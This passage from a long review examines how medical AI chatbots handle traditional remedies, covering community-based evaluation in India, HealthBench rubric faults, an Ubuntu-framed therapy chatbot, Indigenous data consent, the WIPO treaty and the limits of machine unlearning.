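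Whether a herb counts as equivalent to a drug also depends on which drug the researchers choose. The example from Cameroon uses chloroquine, which most African countries, including Cameroon, stopped recommending for ordinary malaria in the 2000s because the parasites had become resistant. A herb that matched chloroquine there might still fail many patients. A model that preferred chloroquine would be out of date about African medicine, but the Cultural Bias Score would record its answer as Western bias.

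If the drug is better in most pairs, a score of 0.8 could be too low. Nimo and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their scores measures whether an answer is correct or could harm a patient. To use the bias score as they intend, they would need to limit it to pairs of treatments that a trial has compared directly.

### The bitter-leaf answer

The paper opens with an illustration of two chatbot answers about treating malaria in Nigeria. The one marked in red is "medically accurate but does not consider the local context". The researchers prefer the one marked in green, which mentions bitter leaf, because it fits local practice.

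Mentioning bitter leaf can improve an answer. Many Nigerians eat the leaves in soup, and someone with a fever may already be drinking the juice. A chatbot that knows this can explain that the juice won't reliably clear malaria parasites, and that the patient needs a blood test and an effective drug the same day. The patient may be more willing to listen to a reply that takes the plant seriously. But if the chatbot presents bitter leaf as the treatment, it encourages the delay in treatment that makes malaria dangerous. The Cultural Bias Score compares only the names of the treatments, so it can't distinguish these two answers.

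Nimo and colleagues reasonably answer the charge that they penalise good medicine by writing that biomedical answers are "not inherently wrong" but may have limited practical value where traditional medicine plays a central role. This is true for a family that can't reach a pharmacy or afford the drug. It is less convincing as a general claim about Africa, for which they cite the unsupported figure that 80% of the population relies on herbal medicine for primary care. It is also hard to tell from a country's name what a patient can obtain. They note that Yoruba and Hausa herbal practices differ within Nigeria.

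A chatbot could ask what treatment the patient can get and how far away the clinic is. If the drug is out of reach, a useful answer would explain how to get it or whom to call, and give honest information about any herb the family wants to use in the meantime. The study has no patient data to show whether the herb is better than no treatment.

Later writers have dropped the condition about equal effectiveness. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, cite Africa Health Check as showing that models default to Western treatments "where local health systems would prescribe otherwise". But a Cameroonian clinic would prescribe a modern antimalarial drug, not *Spilanthes oleracea*. Bui and colleagues are more careful about the general problem, distinguishing knowledge that should be the same everywhere, such as how a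 drug works, from advice that may vary, such as national screening guidelines. They note that no existing benchmark separates the two.

They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical models should give the same answers in every language or adapt them. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. The survey covered no African country and included no patients, so it can't show which approach a Nigerian with a fever would want.

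### Newer models and the opposite test

All five models in Africa Health Check date from 2024, and no one appears to have published results for newer models on its herbal questions. The results are also a poor guide to how ordinary chatbots perform, because all five models had extra medical training. *AfriMed-QA* (2025), a test of African medical knowledge that Nimo helped to build, compared 30 models and found that biomedical ones did worse than general ones. A current general model might answer correctly about far more African plants, or it might choose drugs more often.

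*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) tests newer models and treats cultural information in the opposite way. It adds details about patients from three groups (Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians) to 150 medical licensing exam questions. In one question, for instance, the patient's symptoms began during evening prayer at a mosque. A clinician confirmed that the details did not change the correct answers, so any answer they turned from right to wrong was an error.

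When the questions included both the patient's identity and a cultural setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 92.7% to an average of 86.4%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 92.7% to 86.9%. A neutral sentence about the patient's arrival changed the scores by two points at most. GPT-5.2's drop was less than half as large when it had to explain its answer briefly. The questions didn't involve herbal remedies, but the results show that strong models can make mistakes because a question includes distracting cultural details, as well as because they lack cultural knowledge.

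In this test a model fails if a cultural detail changes its answer, whereas in Africa Health Check such details should move a model towards the herb. Both standards can be right, because a patient's background may change which remedy they have already tried without changing which disease they have. But a developer who trained a model to switch to herbs whenever a prompt mentioned Cameroon could improve its Cultural Bias Score while making its diagnoses worse. The developer would need to run both tests before and after training to catch this.

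## Community members as evaluators of health chatbots in India

Nimo and colleagues reported no checks of their herbal questions by people who use the remedies. Two Indian studies from 2025 show what such checks could add. Both test community validation, in which people from the community a system is meant to serve check its data or answers. Neither study concerns a system built to teach traditional medicine. Samiksha tests general language models on everyday health questions, and Myna Bolo is a chatbot that informs women in Mumbai about reproductive health.

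### How Samiksha gathered its questions

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2026) describes a pilot that ran from June to August 2025. The partners were Microsoft Research India; the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI; and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for data work.

In the first phase, the researchers interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations, four of which had already launched chatbots. The representatives described what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. The researchers then sorted the questions into eight topics, such as maternal health and care of older relatives. The organisations sometimes disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured reassuring, slightly optimistic answers that direct people to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

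In the second phase, 15 paid data workers wrote 810 questions, 270 each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They also adapted 260 English questions from chatbot logs into each language, but the researchers left these out of the test because many made little sense outside the original conversation. For example, one asked how to take "the shadow pill", which probably meant Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow".

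Several of the new questions involve home remedies or family advice. One person has dengue and asks whether papaya leaves help. Another wants to control diabetes without tablets. A third reports that older women at home recommend breastfeeding immediately after birth, but that hospital doctors prevent it. The older women's advice is closer to biomedical guidance, since WHO recommends starting within an hour of birth. A rater who assumed the doctors were right would mark down a good answer.

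The 810 questions don't show how often people ask about each subject, because the workers wrote equal numbers on every topic and the examples they received influenced what they wrote. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues also found that invented questions tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice.

### Where community raters and model judges differed

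In the third phase, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam, each answered all 810 questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the 2,430 answers on four criteria that the researchers had drawn from the interviews. These were whether an answer was clear, helpful, seemed accurate, and was complete without being wordy. For each criterion, the raters chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a voice note explaining why. They also compared the answers in pairs and picked the one they preferred.

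Hamna and colleagues chose not to write an answer key because experts would have needed a lot of time to write one, and a single approved answer might have brought back the institutional bias they wanted to avoid. That choice makes sense for a question about a father who won't give up salty snacks, but less for one about protecting a family from a brother's tuberculosis, where some answers are wrong.

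GPT-4o and Sarvam-M then judged the same answers by the same criteria.

| | Community raters | GPT-4o as judge | Sarvam-M as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most preferred model in pairs | Qwen3 | Sarvam-M | Qwen3 |
| Least preferred model in pairs | Llama | Llama | Llama |
| Correlation with community raters on accuracy | – | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Correlation with community raters on helpfulness | – | 0.09 | 0.02 |

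The researchers checked whether Sarvam-M favoured its own answers and found that it did not. Both model judges gave most answers nearly full marks, while the community raters gave lower and much more varied scores. Across all four criteria, each model judge's scores correlated with the community's at about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two model judges. A correlation of 0.13 means that one set of scores accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

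Hamna and colleagues conclude that people noticed missing information, subtle errors and awkward language that the models overlooked. They may well be right, but the correlations can't establish this because the paper doesn't report how often two community raters agreed on the same answer. If raters often disagreed with each other, their scores would correlate weakly with those of any judge, even a perfect one. The model judges also gave mostly high marks, which left little variation to compare. Having a second person rate a few hundred of the answers would show how much of the disagreement was noise.

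The ratings for accuracy are the hardest to interpret. Raters had to judge only whether an answer seemed trustworthy, and they still said this was difficult. The results include no ratings from clinicians, so if a community rater and GPT-4o disagreed about papaya leaves, readers couldn't tell from the study which was right. Hamna and colleagues therefore recommend separate criteria for experts to judge accuracy and safety. Microsoft reports that Samiksha has since grown to more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages, with 100,000 human evaluations. More ratings measure people's preferences more precisely, but they don't establish whether the answers are medically accurate.

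### Myna Bolo and the HealthBench rubrics

The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's organisation in Mumbai, developed the chatbot Myna Bolo for women from an underserved community. It runs on WhatsApp, retrieves information from a library and can pass a question to a human expert. AP's *How AI health care chatbots learn* (2024) quotes one user, a 32-year-old mother, who lives only with men and had nobody to ask about private health matters.

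Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested Myna Bolo on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations published by OpenAI. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. Every conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion and awards all of its points or none. The score is then:

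points for the criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a rubric offers 10, 6 and 4 points for three pieces of advice and deducts 5 for false reassurance. If an answer includes the first and third pieces of advice but also gives false reassurance, its score is (10 + 4 − 5) / 20 = 0.45.

Dey and colleagues found 637 HealthBench conversations about sexual and reproductive health and used the 330 that consisted of a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 of these and failed to answer the other 86, mainly because they concerned other countries or needed expert knowledge. The automatic grader gave the answers consistently low scores. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers with some training in public or reproductive health, reviewed the answers to find out why. They describe seven cases, and the last column of the table below separates faults in the rubric from faults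 in the answer.

| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the criterion required | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legal to breastfeed in public? | No Indian law against it; a shawl can give privacy | Legal protection in the US | Rubric |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Six fish, including the Indian carp rohu and katla | High-mercury fish to avoid | Both |
| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | Free in government hospitals; 150–300 rupees from a shop | US insurance cover and dollar prices | Rubric |
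| What does IVF cost? | 100,000–250,000 rupees per cycle | Prices for several world regions | Rubric |
| Crying daily two weeks after giving birth | Warm turmeric milk, meditation, herbal tea; a doctor if it continues | Examples of antidepressants | Answer |
| Period almost two weeks late | Common causes; a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | A test if sexually active | Rubric |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Took 48 as hours and gave warning signs | Heavy bleeding may be normal at age 48 | Rubric |

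### Rubric errors and real omissions

The breastfeeding question doesn't name a country, so a chatbot with users all over the world might reasonably mention American law. Myna Bolo's users live in Mumbai, and that detail would only distract them. The costs of a coil and of IVF raise the same problem. The doctors who developed HealthBench came from many countries, but it still has criteria that assume an American patient.

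The fish case is less clear, partly because Dey and colleagues give two versions of the criterion. In one, the answer had to list safe fish from the American market, such as butterfish and whiting, and Myna Bolo lost points for naming Indian fish instead. In the other, in their table of full criteria, it had to name the fish with the most mercury, including shark, swordfish and king mackerel. Myna Bolo named no fish to avoid, which was a real omission because fishmongers in Mumbai sell shark. A better criterion would keep the warning but list high-mercury fish that a woman in Mumbai might buy.

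The most serious omission is in the answer to the new mother, who had been crying every day. Myna Bolo told her that her feelings were normal and recommended a doctor only if they didn't go away. It didn't ask whether she had thought of harming herself or the baby. The mild low mood that many women have after childbirth usually passes within about two weeks, so a doctor would already want to check her for depression. A local reviewer could easily approve the answer, because its remedies are familiar and the woman had asked for herbs. The answer also leaves out the names of drugs, which is defensible. Dey and colleagues object that the antidepressants in the rubric are unavailable in India without a prescription and that a chatbot shouldn't suggest them, but sertraline, one of the drugs, requires a prescription in the US too, so this isn't a cultural difference.

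The wording about a late period suits users who might face disapproval for admitting to sex before marriage, although pregnancy should have come first in the list of causes, not last. In the last case, Myna Bolo could have asked what "48" meant. The rubric's advice is also questionable, because doctors usually investigate heavy bleeding in a woman of 48 to check for disease in the womb lining.

Medical mistakes like this occur elsewhere in HealthBench. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had Japanese doctors adapt 79 of its conversations to Japan. More than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics and were unrelated to Japan. One rubric deducted eight points for correct first-aid instructions.

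Hisada and colleagues then scored the same answers with a plain translation of the rubrics and with the adapted version. The grader's verdict changed on 17.7% of the rewritten criteria. It also changed on 7.3% of the unchanged criteria, which must be due to the grader's inconsistency. The score for one answer about chest pain rose from 0.51 to 0.84, partly because the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. But across 18 models and all 79 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027.

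Foreign criteria can therefore badly distort a single answer's score without changing the average much, which makes them less likely to explain all of Myna Bolo's low scores. Short answers are another likely cause, because HealthBench rewards detail and Myna Bolo keeps its answers brief for users with limited literacy. Dey and colleagues report neither an average score nor the number of answers they considered unfairly marked, so the seven cases aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

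Kenyan researchers suggested a different remedy, which was to base evaluation criteria on clinical guidelines, but they did not test the idea. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they criticised HealthBench for relying on expert opinion and neglecting tropical diseases. National guidelines could be used to correct a wrong drug or emergency number, but would be less useful for deciding whether a woman who shares a phone with her husband can safely receive the answer.

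### Who speaks for the community

Samiksha's 15 question writers were between 19 and 36 years old, 14 had at least an undergraduate education, and all used chatbots regularly. MIT Solve's *Myna Bolo (‘Speak’ in Hindi)* describes the chatbot's intended users as women aged 18 to 30 in urban slums who have completed at least Grade 10. An answer that a graduate finds clear may confuse these users, and women who left school earlier or have no smartphone fall outside both groups. Hamna and colleagues relied on the five health organisations to raise the concerns of poorer and rural people, but each organisation chose only one representative, and the representatives said they couldn't replace actual users.

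Gender affects what raters notice. One of Samiksha's example questions comes from a woman who can't speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything. Her mother might prefer a different answer than she would. Eleven of the 15 question writers were women, but the paper doesn't report the 23 raters' gender or whether women judged the answers about reproductive health. Stanford Impact Labs' *Evidence for AI-Enabled Women's Health Care* reports that around 70% of women in urban India say they cannot leave home even once a day. A rater who has never faced that restriction may see nothing wrong with an instruction to visit a clinic tomorrow.

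Hamna and colleagues give no information about caste, which *Inspect India Evals* (2026) lists with religion, language and class among the identities that shape Indian society. In traditional medicine, caste can influence whose knowledge people respect. In parts of northern India, many of the traditional birth attendants known as dais come from Dalit communities, and higher-caste families have long treated their work as polluting. A panel drawn from those families might accept a Sanskrit text on childbirth as part of its tradition and reject what the dais know. Recruiting dais as well would help, as long as the developer protected information about their caste.

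Healers have their own interests at stake when they rate a chatbot. Neither study faced this problem because neither used healers as raters. A healer may know better than anyone how to prepare a remedy but also earn money by selling it. A chatbot that explains the remedy for free could take away customers, so the healer might have a reason to reject an accurate answer or approve a flattering one. Celebrated physicians are in a similar position. In the Chinese projects, Gu Xiaohong and Hu Kaiwen co-wrote studies that used their own prescriptions as the standard. A developer could ask healers what they sell and consult former patients, including some who gave up on the treatment.

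Payment can influence the results too. Samiksha's workers received 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each evaluation, while the health organisations received nothing. In the Microsoft video *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*, Bali says that Karya pays 20 times the minimum wage. India's national wage floor in 2025 was 178 rupees a day, or about 22 an hour for an eight-hour day. To earn 20 times that, a worker would have had to write a question about every 80 seconds. Hamna and colleagues don't report how long the work took, but writing and revising careful questions probably took longer.

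Piece rates reward speed, and people who depend on the work may hesitate to criticise what they are shown. The training appears to have reduced this reluctance, because workers became more critical once they understood that the models were being judged, not them. A community must also be free to refuse to take part, whatever the payment.

### What lived experience can reveal

Community members are the best judges of whether an answer is clear to them, respectful and practical for them to follow. They can also tell a developer whether a practice is part of their tradition. Zou's chatbot recommends combining six plants from different parts of Africa, and a few conversations with healers in each region could have shown whether anyone does this. Such checks have to include people who would know the practice, since an Ogiek villager may not have heard of a remedy that Ogiek healers use.

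Rare harm is much harder for community members to notice. Suppose a remedy seriously injures one in every 1,000 people who take it. In a neighbourhood where 100 people have taken it, the chance that nobody has been injured is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. About 3,000 people would have to take it for a 95% chance of at least one injury. Somebody would then have to connect the injury to the remedy, which is unlikely if the injury appears years later, as with the cancers caused by aristolochic acid. Unanimous approval by 23 raters would therefore provide almost no evidence that a remedy is free of such a danger.

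Most dengue patients recover with or without papaya leaves, so recoveries can mislead people about the remedy, and only a trial can establish whether it helps. A few patients become dangerously ill, often just as the fever falls, so a clinician needs to check that a chatbot's answer about papaya leaves includes the warning signs, such as bleeding, severe stomach pain and repeated vomiting. Community raters can judge whether the answer is clear and avoids ridiculing families who use the leaves.

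Trials can also test whether a chatbot changes what people do. The Gates Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of an AI-Powered Chatbot for Heavy Menstrual Bleeding* announces a randomised trial of Myna Bolo with 400 women in Mumbai. A chatbot that scored badly on HealthBench could still do well in such a trial if women understood its advice and saw a doctor sooner.

### An Ubuntu version of a tested therapy

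A South African project, by contrast, used experts and automatic scores but no community raters. In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) adapted cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question harmful thoughts and return to rewarding activities. Many trials have shown that CBT can relieve depression and anxiety. The researchers kept two of its techniques but changed the framing to fit Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are". A CBT therapist might ask what evidence supports a negative thought, while in the Ubuntu version, the question is how the person's family would see the situation.

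Forane and colleagues created a chatbot called Karabo by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 5,711 exchanges adapted from a collection of artificial counselling sessions. An older OpenAI model rewrote the counsellor's replies to add Ubuntu ideas, simplify the English, remove clinical terms, and include Bible verses and African proverbs. The researchers acknowledge that this older model had learned mainly from Western text. A worse problem may be that they define Ubuntu by connectedness, competency and consciousness, but when they describe the rewriting, they list control, commitment and challenge, which come from an American theory of resilience. If the second list was in the prompt, some of the training data presents that theory as Ubuntu.

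Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten exchanges on a five-point scale. The Ubuntu ideas and simpler language averaged 3.82, the proverbs 3.86 and the Bible verses only 2.36. One psychologist said they would not generally bring religion into their practice. Forane and colleagues attribute the low rating to Western professional norms and take it as support for including faith. By that reasoning, either a high or a low rating would have supported the verses. The explanation also fits poorly with their statement that two of the psychologists they worked with have a background in African psychology. The study had no users, although South African users, particularly those who aren't Christian, could have said whether they wanted scripture from a chatbot.

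The researchers tested Karabo on nine cases written with psychologists' help. An automatic program scored its replies for naturalness, clarity and coherence, and most averages were above 0.9 out of 1. The program rates how a reply reads, so these scores are of little use for judging Karabo as therapy. When one user indicated that they had finished, Karabo's polite goodbye received 0.018 for coherence. In another conversation, a user said they felt empty and wondered whether their life had any purpose. Karabo's first reply sympathised and suggested talking to someone they trusted, but didn't ask about thoughts of suicide, an omission the program could not penalise.

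Karabo has a better starting point than a chatbot that recommends an untested herb, because it is based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which has good evidence behind it. But that evidence comes mostly from people treated by trained therapists or with structured programmes, and it may not apply to a chatbot that has changed the questions and added scripture. A developer would need community ratings to check whether users find Karabo's advice respectful and natural, and clinical ratings to check whether it responds safely to a crisis. To find out whether the Ubuntu framing helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to Karabo or to a chatbot offering ordinary CBT, then compare their symptoms several weeks later.

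## Consent and control over indigenous medical knowledge

People often put a community's remedies into a chatbot without asking the community, whose members can rate the chatbot's answers only afterward. Suppose an Inuit elder told a researcher in 1995 how her family treats infected cuts, and agreed that he could use the interview in a report. The report is now on a government website, where AI companies can collect it along with the rest of the web. She consented long before anyone trained such models, so her consent can't have covered this use.

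### What IKTRACE finds in published research

*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches academic literature for Indigenous knowledge. The researchers, from Carleton University in Ottawa, applied it to 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic, published between 1990 and 2023 and totalling about 31,000 pages. The documents mainly concern wildlife, ecosystems and contaminants in traditional food.

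The researchers and their Inuit partners first drew up a list of nine areas of knowledge, including health and well-being, which covers traditional medicines. They started from a workshop in Cambridge Bay in January 2024 and revised the list until December 2025, with Inuit partners defining the terms in their own way. The software then searched the documents by three methods.

| Method | What it looks for | Items found | Result of review |
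|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | Names of peoples, organisations, places and kinds of knowledge | More than 100,000 | One expert reviewed 20% and accepted 94.87% |
| Similarity search | Sentences close in meaning to 11 categories | More than 6,500 | Three experts reviewed 105: 82 useful (78%), 68 in the right category (65%) |
| Extraction by a language model | Ten fields, such as Inuit law and traditional knowledge | More than 64,000 | No figure; some relationships were invented or misattributed |

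Like retrieval, the similarity search compares meanings as lists of numbers. The software averages the lists for a category's typical terms and keeps a sentence if the cosine of the angle between its list and that average is at least 0.5. Two lists pointing in the same direction score 1.

The 94.87% is the share of the software's findings that the expert accepted, so it doesn't measure how much the software missed. An accepted finding may be just the name of an organisation. If the expert really checked 20% of 100,000 entities, that was 20,000 items, or about 55 hours at ten seconds each, so most checks were probably quick. For the similarity search, each of the three experts saw a different set of 35 items, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed.

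Azin and colleagues report "strong community relevance", but the three judges of usefulness to the community were two professors and a doctoral student who work closely with Indigenous communities. Validation led by community members was planned but not yet done. Samiksha's raters in India, whatever their limits, gave their own views.

Azin and colleagues used only published sources, partly to avoid sacred knowledge. This assumes that earlier researchers never published anything people had asked them to keep private. The team had ethics approval and a research licence for their own project, but they don't report checking what the people in the 417 documents had agreed to. They plan to build a chatbot on the results. They have made their datasets public on GitHub, where AI companies also collect training data, and an organised index of Indigenous knowledge is easier to train on than 31,000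 pages of reports.

The same thing happens with herbal medicine, since the Ugandan malaria model also relied on published sources, not on new agreements with the communities.

### The CARE principles and prior consent

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, issued the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. Those who hold the data must be able to show how they are supporting these peoples, whose rights and well-being must come first. CARE complements the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of remedies that anyone can download and combine with other data could satisfy FAIR but violate CARE if the healers never agreed to it.

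Azin and colleagues give two examples of CARE in practice. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence to govern their use. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada forbids unauthorised data mining, and once demanded that AI repositories delete material taken from it. Both organisations held the data themselves, which gave them much more power than a healer whose words appear in somebody else's journal article. CARE also has no legal force. According to WHO and ITU, New Zealand's Māori Data Governance Model, which is meant to guide government agencies, has had limited effect because no law backs it.

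Free, prior and informed consent requires that a community be able to refuse without pressure, decide before the work starts, and understand what it is agreeing to. Under the non-binding United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states should provide redress when outsiders take intellectual or spiritual property without such consent.

Informed consent is difficult to obtain for model training because a developer can't show the community every answer a model will give, as a researcher writing a book about medicinal plants can show them the chapter, or name every company that will later adapt the model. To be honest about the risks, the developer would have to tell the community that the model might give a remedy to strangers, garble it, or combine it with another people's medicine, and that the developer may be unable to take it back. Some communities would still agree,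 particularly if they controlled the system, but a general clause about "research and education" wouldn't tell them enough to decide.

### Knowledge that several peoples share or that is already public

When several peoples know the same remedy, neither the CARE principles nor prior consent settles who decides. For example, communities in Uganda and Nigeria both use bitter leaf, and neither can consent for the other. If every people had a veto, one refusal could stop the rest from sharing what they also know, but if one people's consent were enough, a developer could look for the group most willing to sign.

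Joint agreements are possible where the holders are few and organised. The San and the Khoi of South Africa both have traditional knowledge of rooibos, a plant used for tea and medicine, and in 2019 the rooibos industry agreed to pay them 1.5% of the price farmers receive. That agreement took years to negotiate and covered a single profitable plant, so it would be hard to repeat for the hundreds of remedies in a training set. Members of a people can also disagree with each other. Among the Ogiek, for example, an elected council might agree to record remedies that only those with healing hands may handle.

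Once knowledge is public, nobody can make it secret again, and the people a published text describes may not have agreed to its publication. Copyright usually belongs to the researcher or the publisher, and it protects the wording but not the remedy. Many open-access articles carry a licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the authors, so a company could comply with the licence without ever contacting the healers.

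Asking for consent makes little sense for remedies that have been in print for centuries, such as turmeric for wounds, and the remaining issues are credit and payment. Consent still matters for a recipe that an anthropologist published in 1990 against a healer's wishes, and a developer could still leave it out even though it is easy to find online.

### What the WIPO treaty requires

International law has dealt with traditional medicine mainly through patents. Campaigners use the word biopiracy for taking a people's plants or knowledge for profit without permission. One case in *The 2024 WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources* (Xu, 2026) is the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar, the source of a leukaemia drug from which Eli Lilly reportedly made $100 million a year while Madagascar received nothing.

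The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on patents involving genetic resources and traditional knowledge on 24 May 2024. Under the treaty, a patent applicant whose invention is "based on" a genetic resource, such as a plant, must disclose the resource's country of origin. "Based on" means that the resource or knowledge was necessary for the invention and that the invention depends on it. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge about the resource, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided the knowledge. An applicant who doesn't know this information can name the source instead, such as a scientific article or a public database. An applicant who knows neither must declare so.

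The duty to disclose is weak. Patent offices don't have to verify what applicants disclose, and applicants normally get a chance to correct an omission. A country can't cancel a patent solely for failure to disclose, though it may impose penalties after the grant in cases of fraud. The treaty doesn't require applicants to obtain consent or share profits. Okediji (2025), in *Making Room at the Table*, stresses that the treaty is about patent formalities, not benefit-sharing, but also values it as the first international intellectual property agreement to formally acknowledge Indigenous peoples and their knowledge. Xu calls it a step in the right direction but says it leaves unclear what triggers the duty and how it will be enforced.

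The treaty also isn't in force. It takes effect three months after the fifteenth party joins, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists four: Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru. Peru was the most recent, and WIPO's notice of its ratification is dated 8 July 2026. In September, Brazil's ambassador to the World Trade Organization was still stressing the need for ratifications, according to WHO (2026). India has not signed the treaty, and neither have the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading language models.

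Even if the treaty were in force everywhere, training a model would probably fall outside it, because only a patent application triggers the duty to disclose. A company could train a chatbot on every herbal survey in Uganda and sell subscriptions without disclosing anything. The treaty might apply if someone later used the model to find a promising plant compound and sought a patent. But that applicant might not know which of the millions of training documents the suggestion came from, and could then truthfully declare that the source community is unknown. Margo Bagley, a law professor at Emory University, warned at the same September meeting that AI may make knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace.

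The parties have promised to review the treaty's scope, including its application to new technologies, four years after it takes effect. Even if 11 more countries joined tomorrow, that review would not happen before 2031. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, an agreement under the UN's biodiversity convention, is more relevant because it does deal with consent and benefit-sharing for traditional knowledge. But it relies on national laws, and countries disagree about whether it covers knowledge already in print.

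### Guidance from WHO and ITU

WHO and ITU, in a brief published under their joint initiative with WIPO, warn that AI developers could use traditional knowledge to create and sell products without returning any benefit to the communities. They recommend that governments write national data guidelines with Indigenous peoples who already work on data governance, and with statistics offices and health ministries. They also call for training for developers, practitioners and officials, and for working groups on intellectual property, ethics and regulation.

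These recommendations are sensible but general. None specifies what a developer must tell a community before training a model, or what happens if the community changes its mind. Some parts of the brief also conflict with others. It proposes common data formats to make sharing easier, and suggests that AI could translate oral traditions and "bring hidden knowledge into mainstream research". This wider access is a danger for a people with strict rules about who may hold medical knowledge. Redvers and colleagues argue that even the written records that researchers routinely ask for create problems of control.

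### India's Traditional Knowledge Digital Library

India has tried to protect its medicine by documenting it and restricting access to the records. In 1995 the US patent office granted two scientists a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, and the Indian government got it overturned because the use wasn't new. Xu recounts that opponents of a patent on an antifungal neem extract needed years to defeat it. Examiners had missed the evidence of earlier use partly because much of it was in languages they couldn't read.

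The Traditional Knowledge Digital Library contains translated and classified formulations from Ayurveda, Unani, Siddha and Sowa Rigpa, as well as yoga practices. Leading patent offices can search it under non-disclosure agreements. An examiner who finds a claimed remedy in a centuries-old treatise can reject the application, so nobody has to challenge a patent in court. Indian law also requires patent applicants to disclose where their biological material came from, but this rule doesn't bind people who apply in other countries, according to Policy Circle's *GRATK Treaty exposes limits of traditional knowledge protection*.

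Outsiders can't freely copy the library's organised collection, as they can IKTRACE's public datasets. But most of the underlying books are available, which limits the secrecy. AyurParam's developers collected about 1,000 Ayurvedic texts without needing the library. India's cabinet also agreed in 2022 to open the library gradually to paying users, including companies. WHO and ITU write that its data could be useful for training AI, but they don't discuss how this would fit with the non-disclosure agreements.

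The library would be a poor model for oral traditions. It works because Ayurvedic knowledge was already in print and the Indian state could act for the tradition. Patent examiners can generally reject a claim only by citing knowledge that was already public. A people that wanted this protection for a secret remedy would therefore have to publish it first, which would also make it available for training language models.

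### Withdrawing knowledge from a model

If a community withdraws a remedy from a chatbot that uses retrieval, the developer can delete the document, its embeddings and any stored copies so that later answers no longer draw on them. But the underlying model may have learned the same remedy from the web, so the developer should also ask the model about it with retrieval switched off.

Removing knowledge from trained weights is much less reliable. The only sure method is to retrain the model from scratch without the text, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Cheaper methods, known as unlearning, adjust the weights so that the model is unlikely to produce the unwanted text but keeps its other abilities.

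*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) shows how superficial unlearning can be. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. When the researchers used unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before compression and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The researchers think this happens because these methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding often gives the same values as it would have before unlearning. The tests used news articles and novels, and no one appears to have tested unlearning on traditional remedies. But people do compress small medical models, and a compressed version of AyurParam is already in circulation.

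Further training can also restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The retraining facts gave no clue to the others, so the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

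Leaving material out of the training data works better than trying to remove it from a trained model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed text about biological threats before training 6.9-billion-parameter models, which still performed poorly on the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But developers can filter out only what they know to exclude beforehand, so the method doesn't help a community that objects later. The filtered models could also use the information when it was in the prompt, so a chatbot with web search could still look up an excluded remedy.

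A developer can prepare for communities withdrawing consent by using LoRA to keep a separate set of added weights for each one. Deleting a set restores exactly the model that existed without it. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, extends this idea to larger modules, which data owners train on their own machines and can later remove. Neither method can recall copies that other people have downloaded, or erase what another model has learned from the chatbot's answers.

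Withdrawing consent is even harder when the knowledge is secret. To remove a remedy from a model or block it from the model's output, the developer needs a description of it, so the healers would have to reveal the secret to protect it. And if a neighbouring people has agreed to share the same remedy, deleting the first community's records will not remove it from the model.

### Preservation and the right to refuse

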